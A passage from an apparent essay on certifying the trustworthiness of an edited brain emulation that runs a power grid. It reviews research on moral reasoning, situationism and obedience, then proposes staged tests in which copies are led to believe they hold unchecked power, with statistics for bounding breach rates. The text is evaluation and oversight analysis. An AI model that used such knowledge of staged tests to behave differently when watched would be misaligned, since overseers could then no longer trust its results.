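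A certifier should not read too much into this gap. Most of the studies compared similar numbers of delinquents and non-delinquents, and in such a sample a gap of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. If one young person in twenty is delinquent, the same gap works out to a correlation of only 0.16 in the whole population, because nearly all the variation in scores is then among non-delinquents.

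It is also unclear what causes what. In the 2006 data the gap was 0.52 for delinquents outside institutions, 0.82 for those inside, and 1.34 for those who had been inside for 18 months or more. Perhaps worse reasoners commit worse crimes, but life in an institution may also stunt moral reasoning, and a judge may be more willing to lock up a boy who offers a poor excuse. The gap was also about twice as large for delinquents of low intelligence as for those of average intelligence.

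Emler, Heather and Winton (1978), in *Delinquency and the Development of Moral Reasoning*, asked young people what offences they had committed instead of relying on the courts, and found no link with moral reasoning. This method picks up crimes that the police never heard about, but it depends on candour. Their finding now looks only partly right. In the later meta-analysis by Férriz Romeral and colleagues, studies that measured delinquency by questionnaire gave −0.23, compared with −0.36 for young people in institutions, and the difference could be due to chance. However, the meta-analysis also found signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished, so the true links may be weaker.

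Petronio (1980) found that young offenders who were back in court within two years of starting probation had higher moral judgment scores than those who were not. Petronio suggested that the repeat offenders appealed to higher standards to make their own conduct look less bad. If this is right, an edit that improved the engineer's moral reasoning could also make her better at excusing her own misconduct.

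Psychopathy is a more direct test of whether knowing what is right makes people do it, because callousness and disregard for rules are part of its definition. In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) combined 23 sets of results from 4,376 people. Psychopathy correlated only 0.16 with abnormal answers on moral decision tasks and 0.10 with abnormal answers on moral reasoning tasks. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, someone in the more psychopathic half of the population has about a 53% chance of being in the worse half for moral reasoning, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

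### Words against deeds

Some experiments have posed the same dilemma both hypothetically and apparently for real. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) showed some students two cages, one containing five mice and the other a single mouse. They told the students that a machine would give the five mice a painful shock unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. No shock was actually given. Of the students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only imagined the situation said they would.

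The students had also answered standard written dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Their answers did not predict who would press the button, though they did predict some of how people felt and thought while deciding. The engineer faces the same kind of choice when she has to decide whether to cut off one town to keep the power on in ten others. Examiners who wanted to know if she would do it could not safely rely on her answers to written dilemmas.

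The students did not behave worse than their answers to the dilemmas. They were more willing to harm one mouse to spare five than people who only imagined the choice, and many philosophers would call that the better decision. The study is also a hard test for the dilemmas to pass, because each student made only one yes-or-no decision and 84% decided the same way, which left little variation to predict.

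In *What We Say and What We Do*, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) let people keep money if someone else received painful electric shocks, and the more they kept, the worse the shocks. People who only imagined the choice were much kinder than those who made it. In a second study, the experimenters added details to the imaginary version, including what the person stood to gain, and the answers moved closer to what people did when the choice was real. So a bare question like "Would you hurt someone for money?" may predict conduct badly partly because it omits the amount. A certifier who must use hypothetical questions should at least include specific details, such as the size of the bribe and the name of the town.

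Ethics professors provide a larger natural experiment, since they reason about morality for a living. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed 198 of them, along with other philosophers and professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and replying to students' emails, and checked some of the answers directly. The ethicists had stricter views on some of these matters but did not behave clearly better on any of them. About 60% of the ethicists thought it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, not far below the 45% of those outside philosophy.

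Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on nearly all the issues. The exception was meat, where the ethicists held stricter views and also reported eating less.

All these people are professors, who probably differ less from one another in moral reasoning than members of the public do. Keeping in touch with one's mother is also very different from running a country's power grid. Even so, ethicists know about as much moral theory as an editor could hope to put into an emulation, and that knowledge does not seem to have improved their conduct much.

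### What a correlation of 0.22 is worth

Suppose the engineer scores two standard deviations above average on a moral identity scale, which puts her in the top 2 or 3% of people. If scores and conduct both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.22, her expected conduct is 2 × 0.22 = 0.44 standard deviations above average. The conduct of people with her score varies around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.22²), or about 0.98. The chance that her conduct is below average is therefore about 33%.

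The same score is more informative about the extremes. Only 1.6% of people who score as high as she does are among the worst 5% in conduct, compared with 5% of people overall (arithmetic, on the same assumptions). A questionnaire that cuts the worst cases by two thirds would be valuable to a firm that hires thousands of people, but much less useful to a government that is choosing one controller, especially if it intends to copy her.

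Even a higher correlation would not show whether someone meets the certificate's standard of at most one deliberate breach per 100,000 opportunities. A correlation describes how people rank relative to one another, and nobody can work out a breach rate from a rank. Depending on how honest the population is, someone below average might meet the standard, or the best person might fail it.

The figures also describe differences between people, while an edit changes one person. Rest and colleagues cite a review of more than 50 attempts to teach moral reasoning. It found that discussing dilemmas raised DIT scores by 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 in the comparison groups. If the whole correlation of 0.20 between reasoning and behaviour exists because better reasoning improves behaviour, a gain of 0.41 would improve conduct by about 0.08 standard deviations, too little to notice.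 If schooling or a stable home causes both, raising the score might not improve conduct at all.

An editor could no doubt raise the engineer's score by far more than a classroom discussion does. But the edit would make her unlike anyone in the samples, so the correlation would be even weaker evidence about her than it was before, when she had the kind of mind that psychologists have studied.

### What defenders of the tests say

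Rest held that good conduct takes more than judgment. In his four-component model, a person has to notice that a situation raises a moral question, judge what is right, put that ahead of other aims, and have the courage and persistence to carry it through. A test of judgment would miss failures in the other three components. The engineer might not realise that a district she is about to cut off contains a dialysis clinic. She might realise it, judge correctly that the clinic should keep its power, and still want the bribe more. Or she might mean to refuse the bribe but lose her nerve when the minister starts shouting.

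Defenders add that a single act is a poor measure of a person's conduct, so even a perfect test would predict that act badly. Some invented numbers show how much the two points together could lower the correlation. If the four components were independent and equally important, and together fully determined a person's general level of conduct, each would correlate at 0.5 with it. If judgment were then measured by a test with a reliability of 0.8, and conduct by one act with a reliability of 0.2, the expected correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.20, which is almost exactly what the meta-analyses found.

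The match is partly luck, since many of the studies measured conduct over more than one act and the components are unlikely to be independent. But it shows that judgment can be quite important even when its correlation with conduct is 0.2. The results with the ethics professors and the mice do not refute Rest either, because he would expect people with excellent judgment to fail in other ways.

This defence of the research is convincing, but it is less reassuring for a certifier, who would need equally good tests of the other three components and would have to repeat them all after the edit. The argument about noisy acts also assumes that each person has a steady underlying level of conduct, and situationists doubt that most people do.

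## Whether there is a stable character to measure

Suppose examiners watch the engineer turn down a contractor's bribe. Most of us would then expect her to tell a parliamentary committee the truth too, because we think both depend on her honesty. A certifier has to make many such inferences, since nobody can test every situation she will meet in a year of running the grid. Situationism is the view that features of situations explain moral conduct better than broad, stable traits like honesty do. If situationism is right, her refusal helps predict how she will respond to similar bribes, but it is little evidence that she would be truthful to a committee.

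Psychologists argued bitterly over this view in the 1970s, and many had given it up by the 1980s. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris revived it in the late 1990s as an objection to Aristotelian virtue ethics.

### The argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) reconstructs the situationist argument roughly as follows. If most people had broad traits that were virtues or vices, suitable experiments would show most people behaving as those traits require. Experiments do not show this, so most people do not have such traits.

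Doris distinguishes stable traits from consistent ones. A stable trait shows itself repeatedly in similar situations, while a consistent one also shows itself in very different situations, including those that make good conduct hard. An engineer who always refuses cash from contractors has a stable disposition, but to be consistent she would also have to refuse favours from ministers and admit her own mistakes. Doris accepts that people are often stable but denies that they are typically consistent. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998), he replaces broad traits with "local" ones, which can be as narrow as helping someone who has dropped papers when one has just found a coin. Good and bad local traits, he argues, often exist side by side in one person. To predict what somebody would do in a particular situation, he would usually bet on whatever most other people do in it.

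The conclusion is about most people, and Doris allows that a few may be truly virtuous or vicious. Harman went further in 1999, writing that there may be no such thing as character. But in *Skepticism about Character Traits*, Harman (2009) claimed only that social psychology makes the existence of character traits less obvious. Even this weaker claim matters to a certifier, who needs positive evidence that honesty in one situation will carry over to another.

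### The experiments

The largest and oldest body of evidence comes from Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May (1928), who gave 33 behavioural tests to 10,865 American schoolchildren, mostly in the fifth to eighth grades. The tests took place in classrooms, at home, at play and in athletics, and gave children chances to be honest or dishonest, to help others and to control themselves. *Vindicating virtue* (Croom, 2014) reports that the average correlation between any two tests was only about 0.20. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, a child in the better half on one test had only about a 56% chance of being in the better half on another.

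With so many children, chance can't explain the low figure. But it may be low partly because the word "honesty" covers so much. A child may have different views about stealing, copying answers and lying to a teacher. Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to describe honest people and honest behaviour, and found that telling the truth was more central to their idea of honesty than not stealing or not cheating. A certificate that a mind reports truthfully should therefore rest mainly on tests of truthful reporting, since tests of theft may measure something else.

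John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a talk, in some cases on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in an alley, coughing and groaning. Of the students who thought they had a few minutes to spare, 63% helped, compared with 45% of those who thought the assistant was ready for them and 10% of those who thought they were late.

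These percentages come from only 40 students, apparently in groups of 8, 22 and 10. One late student helped, and two more would have raised that group's figure from 10% to 30%. The effect of hurry is plausible, but the study gives only a rough idea of its size. Croom also objects that seminarians have no training in dealing with strangers who may be sick or dangerous. This objection seems weak, because the experimenters also counted indirect help, such as telling somebody else about the man, which takes no training.

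Doris points out that some of the late students may have seen that the man needed help and hurried on, while others may have been in too much of a hurry to notice. If the engineer failed a similar test, examiners would need to know which had happened. An alarm about the dialysis clinic would help her if she had failed to notice the need, but not if she had noticed and carried on.

The least dependable of these studies is also about helping. In shopping malls in San Francisco and Philadelphia, Alice Isen and her colleague Levin (1972) left a dime in the coin-return slot of a public telephone for some callers to find. As each caller walked away, a woman who did not know whether they had found a dime dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped her, compared with one of the other 25.

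The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports "replication problems" with the finding that a ten-cent coin raised the rate of helping from 4% to 88%. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance and should have been easy to replicate. The encyclopedia also says that many other studies have found a similar effect of mood on helping. A certifier can reasonably believe that a good mood makes people more helpful, but shouldn't believe that a ten-cent coin has so large an effect.

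Stanley Milgram's obedience studies are more directly relevant to somebody who will take orders from a government. In the study he published in 1963, forty men gave fake electric shocks, which they believed were real, to a learner in another room whenever he got an answer wrong. If a man hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, up to four times and more insistently each time. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. All forty men went to at least 300 volts, and 26 went to the maximum of 450. In a later version, participants could hear the learner screaming and demanding to be let out, and 65% still went to the maximum.

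The psychologist Jerry Burger later repeated the procedure up to 150 volts and found obedience only a little lower than Milgram had. The finding therefore seems much more reliable than the dime finding. Milgram also found that obedience disappeared when two experimenters gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, with participants stopping there or one step later.

The helping and obedience studies observed each person in one situation, once. They show that changing the situation changes how many people behave well, but not that individuals are inconsistent. Each seminarian might, for example, stop for a groaning stranger unless he is more than a certain number of minutes late, with a limit of an hour for the kindest student and zero for the least kind. Hurry would then greatly reduce the number who help, but a kinder student would never pass by when a less kind one, equally late, would have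 stopped. Only Hartshorne and May observed the same people in many situations, so the case against consistency depends mostly on evidence from schoolchildren.

This is a gap in the argument, but it does not help the certifier much. The public needs to know the engineer's limit rather than whether she is kinder than most people, and the experiments suggest that many people's limits are lower than we would guess.

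### Would a virtuous person behave consistently?

Many defenders of Aristotle accept that most people did badly in these experiments but deny that this is a problem, because they think virtue has always been rare. Michael DePaul argues that the results are pretty much what Plato would have predicted, and Aristotle thought most people avoid doing wrong because they fear punishment. Doris replies that virtue becomes less attractive as an ideal if almost nobody can come close to it, because its defenders have wanted to use it to educate people and explain their behavior.

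The theory of virtue survives if virtue is rare, but the certifier's job becomes harder. If almost everybody lacks robust honesty, the engineer probably lacked it before the edit. One good act is not enough to identify the exceptions, since the late student who stopped may have been unusually virtuous or may have misjudged the time. But if even a few people have such a character, a human brain can support it, so the editors are attempting something possible.

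Another reply is that experimenters are looking for the wrong thing. Rachana Kamtekar argues in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004) that character is a person's whole set of motivations, including her beliefs about the world and her ultimate goals. In a virtuous person, practical reason has organized these so that they support one another. Such a person responds to what matters in each case, and her conduct may look erratic to anyone who does not know her reasons. Julia Annas makes a similar claim about virtue, though she rejects the appeal to its rarity.

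The engineer might cut power to a suburb on Monday and spare it on Tuesday. Residents might call this arbitrary until they learned that a clinic's backup generator had failed overnight. An examiner who expected the same action on both days would have marked her down for good judgment. On Kamtekar's account, the hurried seminarians' behaviour is also partly defensible, because they may have thought it important not to keep people waiting. The account doesn't defend any callers who helped only because they had found a dime, since finding a coin is no reason to help a stranger.

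The public also needs more than consistency with a person's own values. Someone who takes bribes only when her family is short of money may be consistent in putting her family first. This is another reason to judge people against published rules.

In *Errors about errors* (2002), Gopal Sreenivasan accepts the experimental data for the sake of argument but argues that the experimental situations are inadequate tests of a trait, partly because the person and the observer may see the same situation differently. If a boy pockets coins left on a table by a psychologist, the psychologist may record a theft, while the boy may think that anyone who finds lost money can keep it. The same boy might never take a coin from a friend's coat, and his behaviour would then be inconsistent only under the psychologist's description of it.

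Psychologists have built a model of personality around this point. Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book did much to start the original quarrel, later complained that readers had misread him as saying people have no consistency at all. He and his colleagues watched children at a summer camp and recorded how each child responded to events such as teasing by a peer or a warning from an adult. They described each child by a pattern of "if this, then that". One child might become aggressive when teased but not when warned, and another might do the opposite. Such a pattern can stay the same for years even though the child's behaviour changes from hour to hour.

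Whether two situations count as the same depends on what they mean to the person. A man who can't bear criticism may react to it the same way at the office and at the bowling alley. For the engineer, a sneer from a colleague might resemble the mayor's old insult more closely than a polite request from the mayor would. Examiners should therefore choose test situations partly by how she sees them. They would have to find this out again after an edit, because removing her resentment may also change what she notices and what she takes as an insult.

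In *The Indispensability of Character* (2001), Joel Kupperman moves partly towards Doris's position by exploring the idea that traits are specific to kinds of situation and make conduct probable, not certain. The engineer's certificate already gives a separate breach rate for each kind of situation. It could be sound even if Doris is right about broad traits, provided that the engineer is stable within each kind and that examiners have classified the situations correctly.

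### Is conduct really so inconsistent?

Croom observes that a correlation of 0.20 is not zero. Some of Hartshorne and May's children were more honest or more helpful than others in the same situations, and situations alone can't explain that. He also thinks it is misleading to draw conclusions about adults from children, whose habits are still forming. That seems right, though it justifies testing adults rather than assuming they would do well.

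The children's reputations are better evidence of consistency. Teachers' and classmates' opinions of how helpful each child was correlated at 0.81, and children's total scores on the tests of helpfulness correlated at 0.61 with their reputations. Personal experience therefore matched the tests fairly well here, although Harman compares our confidence in other people's characters to that of psychotherapists who believe in their methods because of personal experience. Teachers and classmates mostly saw the children at school, so they may have agreed about a local trait, such as being helpful in class.

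Harman thinks that ordinary judgments of character suffer from the "fundamental attribution error", our habit of attributing what people do to their character and overlooking their situation. Steve Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, doubts that the effects psychologists have found in the laboratory are common in everyday life. If Clarke is right, the engineer's colleagues may be better judges of her character than Harman supposes, at least as it was before the edit.

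Laboratory studies may also exaggerate how passive people are. In a 1969 experiment, people heard a crash and a woman crying out in pain in the next room. 70% of those who were alone tried to help, but only 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied 219 security-camera recordings of aggression in public in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in 91% of them.

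That is reassuring for victims but less useful for predicting what a particular bystander will do. On average, 3.8 of 16.3 bystanders intervened, or about 23%. People in a city with many bystanders can rely on someone to step in even though most do not, but a grid with one controller, or with many copies of her, lacks that protection.

The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver explain many of the famous results by fear of embarrassment. A person who hears a crash and sees a stranger sitting calmly may worry about looking foolish if she rushes in. This fear is part of her psychology and may be quite stable. Her character therefore still helps explain what she does, because the stranger influences her through a less admirable part of it.

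Christian Miller's theory of mixed traits is similar. He thinks most people have broad traits that are too good to be vices and not good enough to be virtues. Someone with a mixed trait might sincerely want to help others but also badly want to avoid looking foolish. She will help when she is alone but sit still beside a calm stranger, and both acts will come from the same trait.

This seems the most convincing account of ordinary people. It explains why scores for different situations are weakly related and why small changes in a situation can matter so much. Examiners can also use it to look for the motives that compete with honesty and the circumstances in which they override it. But a person whose behavior this theory predicts can still fail certification. If the engineer conceals mistakes whenever admitting them would humiliate her, the certifier can use this mainly as evidence that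 she should not have the job.

Vranas (2004), in *The Indeterminacy Paradox*, argues that most people would behave deplorably in many situations and admirably in many others. He concludes that most of us are not good, bad or in between, because no overall verdict fits. A certifier can avoid this problem by certifying only that the candidate behaves well in every situation the job includes. She could pass even if she would be a terrible juror or cheat at cards, although anything bad found outside the job would be a reason to test her harder.

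### What averaging can do

Around 1980, the psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that many of his colleagues had underestimated people's consistency because they relied on single acts. Averaging many acts, which is called aggregation, tends to cancel out chance influences such as a headache or a misread question.

If any two tests of honesty correlate at r = 0.23, the figure Croom gives for Hartshorne and May's tests of altruism, the average of n such tests has a reliability of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). For 30 tests this is 6.9 / 7.67, or about 0.90. If the same people took another 30 tests of the same sort, their two averages would correlate at about 0.90. A group that looked inconsistent when we compared any two tests would therefore look very consistent when we compared two sets of 30.

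An average of many tests predicts a single new test less well than it predicts another such average. Its correlation with a single new test is the square root of the product of the average's reliability and r, the correlation between two single tests. For 30 tests, this is √(0.90 × 0.23), or about 0.45.

| Tests averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
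| 5 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.48 |

The last column can't go above √0.23, or 0.48, however many tests we give. More testing averages out the chance influences on our estimate of the person, but chance influences such as headaches and misread questions will still affect the new act.

If the engineer scores two standard deviations above average over 30 tests, and everything follows a bell curve, the chance that her next act will be worse than the average person's is about 15%. That is a large risk to take with a country's electricity, but it is much lower than the 33% for someone who scores equally high on a moral identity scale. Examiners who can use only one of these measures should therefore observe what people do.

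Whether the limit matters depends on what people fear. If they mainly fear a steady loss from small frauds, they need to know her average conduct, and thirty tests estimate it well. But if they fear that she will one day use the grid to bring down the government, a thousand honest meter readings would not make up for that one act. They need to predict it, and it may be unlike anything in the tests.

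Repeating the same test may remove part of the uncertainty. The figure of 0.23 comes from comparing different tests, and the variation it leaves unexplained includes both chance and stable habits specific to one situation. Suppose, for illustration, that results from the same test given twice correlate at 0.60. Examiners who gave that test many times could then predict the next result with a correlation of up to √0.60, or about 0.77. Doris's point about local traits helps the certifier here, since the best evidence of how somebody handles bribes is how she has handled them before. Repeated testing helps only where examiners can stage the situation they are worried about.

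### A person as a range of conduct

William Fleeson, another psychologist, proposes describing how honest a person is from moment to moment instead of asking whether she is honest. On his view, a trait is partly a distribution of states. Someone who is fairly honest has many honest moments, some very honest ones and a few dishonest ones. Her average can stay much the same from week to week while her behaviour varies a lot within a single day. This would explain both the weak correlations that Hartshorne and May found and the reputations that children nonetheless had.

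Researchers study these distributions by questioning people several times a day over days or weeks. Meindl, Jayawickreme and colleagues (2015) used this method to study morality, with questions such as whether the person had just tried to make someone believe something false. Studies of this kind have found reliable differences between people's averages and a great deal of variation within each person. More recent work using the same method found that people are less truthful when trying to avoid disapproval.

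These studies follow the same people through ordinary life, which Milgram and the others did not. However, they rely on people to report their own honesty truthfully, and an ordinary week contains few large temptations. They are good evidence that someone who seldom tells small lies this week will seldom tell them next week, but much weaker evidence of what she would do for ten million dollars.

Fleeson's approach suits an edited emulation in one respect, since examiners could use it to describe the range of her conduct, especially the worst of it. A correlation across a thousand copies of her would mostly reflect chance, because the copies all start from the same saved state.

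### Shifting the average or narrowing the range

An edit could make her more honest on average, more consistent, or both. Suppose we could score the honesty of each of her acts from 0 to 100 and count anything below 40 as a serious breach. Before the edit, her scores follow a bell curve with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 15, so about one act in 260 is a serious breach.

If an edit raises the average to 85 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, the rate falls to about one in 740. If it leaves the average at 80 but reduces the standard deviation to 10, the rate falls to about one in 32,000. A test of average honesty would detect only the first change, although the second makes her far safer. Neither would meet the certificate's limit of one deliberate breach in 100,000 opportunities.

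The bell curve probably makes both edits look better than they are, because serious breaches may come from a particular kind of situation rather than from rare bad luck. Suppose the job involves ten equally common kinds of situation, and she is honest 95% of the time in nine of them but only 50% of the time in the tenth, when somebody she admires asks her to lie. Her overall rate is 90.5%. One edit makes her perfectly honest in the nine easier kinds but doesn't change the tenth. Another raises her honesty in the tenth to 95% and leaves the rest as they were. Both edits bring her overall rate to 95%, but only the second makes her more consistent, because after the first a minister she admires could still get her to lie half the time.

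No evidence shows which sort of result a real edit would produce. The research suggests that ordinary people's good conduct depends on many motives and on how they see each situation, so it would be surprising if one change to a brain strengthened honesty equally in all of them. Weakening a specific competing motive, such as fear of embarrassment, might work better. That could improve the person's conduct in many situations at once, but the same fear may also have kept them from some bad behaviour.

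If emulations think much as people do, an unedited one would probably react to hurry, mood and authority in the same way. But its operators could control some of these influences more easily. They could run the engineer faster when a storm was coming, giving her hours to consider a decision that a human controller would have seconds to make. This might prevent more breaches than editing her honesty, and examiners could check it more easily.

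### Great power as a new situation

Everything so far depends on examiners testing the engineer in situations like the ones she will face. Once she has great power, fewer people can punish her, more people want favours from her, and a single decision affects far more lives. Even her stable local traits may not carry over, because she has never been in such a situation and her usual reasons for behaving well may no longer apply.

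Supervision alone can make a large difference to how honestly people behave. Time's *Cheater Children* reported on tests that May gave to 245 children in a Manhattan school. When teachers watched closely, only 3% of the children cheated. When the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheaters passed notes. An examiner who saw only the supervised session would have overestimated the children's honesty.

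Asking the engineer what she would do with great power might not help, even if she answered sincerely. Milgram described his experiment to people who had not taken part and asked how far they would go. Doris reports that their average answer was about 150 volts and that nobody expected to go beyond 300. They thought at most 1 or 2% of other people would go to the end. In the version of the experiment Doris compares with these answers, participants stopped at 360 volts on average, and 65% went to the end.

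Doris's general advice is to predict that a person will do what most people do in the same situation. That works for telephone callers, but few humans have held great power without effective checks, and no emulation has. Historical rulers are also a poor sample, since many had to fight for power and the engineer would be appointed.

He also suggests relying less on character and more on avoiding dangerous situations. A married person tempted by a colleague should turn down the dinner invitation rather than rely on willpower after some wine. Harman similarly wants to put less effort into building character and more into arranging institutions to keep people out of situations where they will act badly. Milgram's participants stopped when two authorities disagreed, and requiring two independent controllers to approve a regional blackout might likewise prevent some breaches, whatever the engineer's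 character.

This is good advice wherever people can follow it. Following it also reduces the power she holds alone, which brings her situation closer to those in which examiners have seen her behave well. The case for certifying her character is strongest where others can't limit her power this way, but evidence from ordinary situations is also weakest there. Examiners could get better evidence only by staging a situation in which she believed she already controlled the grid and nobody could stop her.

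## Testing copies in staged situations

Examiners could probably trick a human engineer only once into believing that she controlled the grid and nobody could stop her. She would remember the deception, so a second attempt would teach them much less. If she were an emulation, they could restore the state they saved before the test, and she would not remember the test. Shulman wanted to use such tests to discover emulations' loyalties, but he did not say how to run them or how many would be enough.

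### What copies make possible

The seminarians who hurried past a groaning man each went down the alley only once, so nobody knows whether any of them had a definite limit on how late he could be and still stop. With copies of the engineer, examiners could look for her limit. Suppose the lowest sum she would accept is somewhere between $1,000 and $1 billion. The examiners offer one copy $1 million. If she refuses, they offer the next copy about $32 million, and if she accepts, they offer the next one about $32,000. Each offer halves the range on a logarithmic scale, so they need only seven copies to find the sum to within about 11%. They couldn't do this with a single human subject, because she would become suspicious at the second offer.

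The search works only if she has a definite price. She might take $50,000 in one mood and turn it down in another, or refuse a billion because nobody would seriously offer it. Copies help here too, because examiners can replay one situation many times, though they must change something each time to learn anything new. Two copies that start from the same saved state, receive the same inputs and use the same random numbers will do the same thing. But if examiners change only the random numbers, which stand in for small chance events in a living brain, they can see how much her response to that one offer depends on chance. Psychologists have never been able to separate chance from stable habit so cleanly in a person.

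### Running the tests

Examiners begin by listing situations of each kind the certificate covers. The engineer's certificate covers seven kinds, from equipment faults to periods when nobody is checking. For each kind, examiners need scenarios detailed enough to act out. They can find these in accident reports and corruption trials, or hire people to think of ways to corrupt the engineer.

They then vary how much she would gain by misbehaving, how much pressure she is under, and how likely she thinks she is to be found out. With four levels of temptation, five of pressure and five of observation, one story has 100 versions, and ten stories make 1,000 situations. Testing every combination is worthwhile because one weakness may appear only alongside another. She might refuse a large bribe on a quiet afternoon, and stay calm in a storm when nobody is offering money, but take the bribe during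 a storm because one more blackout would attract no attention.

The examiners then put the edited and unedited versions through every situation. Both must start with the same memories, so the editors should work on a copy of the saved state and keep the original unchanged for comparison. The two runs will soon diverge, since one version may phone a colleague when the other doesn't, so the examiners must make sure that the important events happen in both. For example, the bribe offer should still come at three o'clock even if one version has cancelled the meeting where the contractor was going to make it.

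A third version with a random edit of about the same size would be a useful control. If that version also commits fewer breaches than the original, the real edit may have worked only by making her duller or more timid. One reviewer of the worm-driven virtual fly asked for much the same control.

Finally, people who don't know which version they are watching score her conduct. They should have a written definition of a breach before the first run, and two of them should score each run separately. If the edit has made the engineer noticeably more polite, the scorers will recognise the edited version from her conversation, so they should see only which lines she cut and what she reported. They also need to count failures to act, because an engineer who has become too timid to cut anyone off will have few chances to do it corruptly.

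### Comparing the two versions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unedited version commits a breach in 40 of the 1,000 situations and the edited version in 20. Both versions commit a breach in ten of the situations.

| | Edited version behaves well | Edited version commits a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited version behaves well | 950 | 10 |
| Unedited version commits a breach | 30 | 10 |

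The two versions got the same score in 960 situations, so only the other 40 help to show which is better. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses just those 40. If the edit had made no difference, each of them would be as likely to favour one version as the other, and we would expect about 20 each way. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

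χ² = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

If the edit had no effect, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about twice in a thousand experiments. Testing both versions on the same situations makes the evidence stronger. If the examiners had used a separate set of 1,000 situations for each version, the same totals of 40 and 20 would have given a χ² of only 6.9, because one set might have been harder.

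This is good evidence that the edit reduced breaches in situations like these, but the size of the reduction is less certain. The best estimate is 20 fewer breaches per thousand situations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 32.

It is also nowhere near enough for the certificate. The edited version still breached in 2% of situations, which is 2,000 times the limit of one deliberate breach per 100,000 opportunities. Her rate at work might be lower, since the tests probably include far more temptations than an ordinary year would. But the certificate applies its limit separately to bribes and threats, which the examiners were staging.

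In ten situations, only the edited version misbehaved. An edit for kindness may have made her believe a forged plea for help that the old engineer would have recognized as fake, or the difference may be chance, since either version might act differently with different random numbers. Examiners can find out by rerunning those ten situations a hundred times with each version. McNemar's test also counts every breach equally, so an edit that prevented 30 false expense claims and caused ten citywide blackouts would get the same χ² of 10.

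Another problem is that the calculation assumes the 1,000 situations are independent, but they come from only ten stories, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 unrelated situations would. If 25 of the 30 improvements occurred in versions of one story about a contractor, the editors may have fixed her attitude to contractors and little else.

### Proving that a failure is rare

Now suppose a better edit produces a version who never commits a breach in testing. Drug researchers often face a similar result, when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect, how many patients they studied, and for how long. It adds that finding no cases never proves a drug is harmless, but does limit how common the harm can be.

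Suppose the engineer's true breach rate is p. Her chance of getting through n independent trials without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit for 95% confidence as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand clean trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, that her breach rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

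Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour at human speed. If each trial lasts an hour, three million trials would cost $60 billion to $240 billion.

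| Breach rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $60 million to $240 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $6 billion to $24 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | $60 billion to $240 billion |

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the same rule applies to each subgroup separately, so the engineer's certificate needs the number of trials in the middle row for each of its seven kinds of situation. The total is 2.1 million trials, which would cost $42 billion to $168 billion.

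These prices are uncertain because the memo's calculations are rough and an AI system wrote most of its appendices. According to the memo, emulations might also run at up to five times human speed, which would cut the cost of each emulated hour to a fifth on the same chips. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the whole programme would cost between $420 million and $1.7 billion, which a government might well pay to protect a national grid. People would also have to score the runs. If two people each spent a quarter of an hour on every run, the scoring works out to a year's work for nearly 600 people, which is expensive but possible.

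Even an engineer who deserves the certificate may not get it. If her true breach rate is one in a million, a tenth of what the certificate allows, she still has a 26% chance of at least one breach in 300,000 trials and an 88% chance of at least one in all 2.1 million. Examiners can allow for this by deciding beforehand to accept one breach in a larger number of trials. The bound is then about 4.7/n, so each kind of situation needs 474,000 trials instead of 300,000.

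### Lessons from safety-critical software

Engineers have had this problem for decades with software that controls aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system that is allowed to fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion. A single test unit that just met this standard would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With ten thousand units running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

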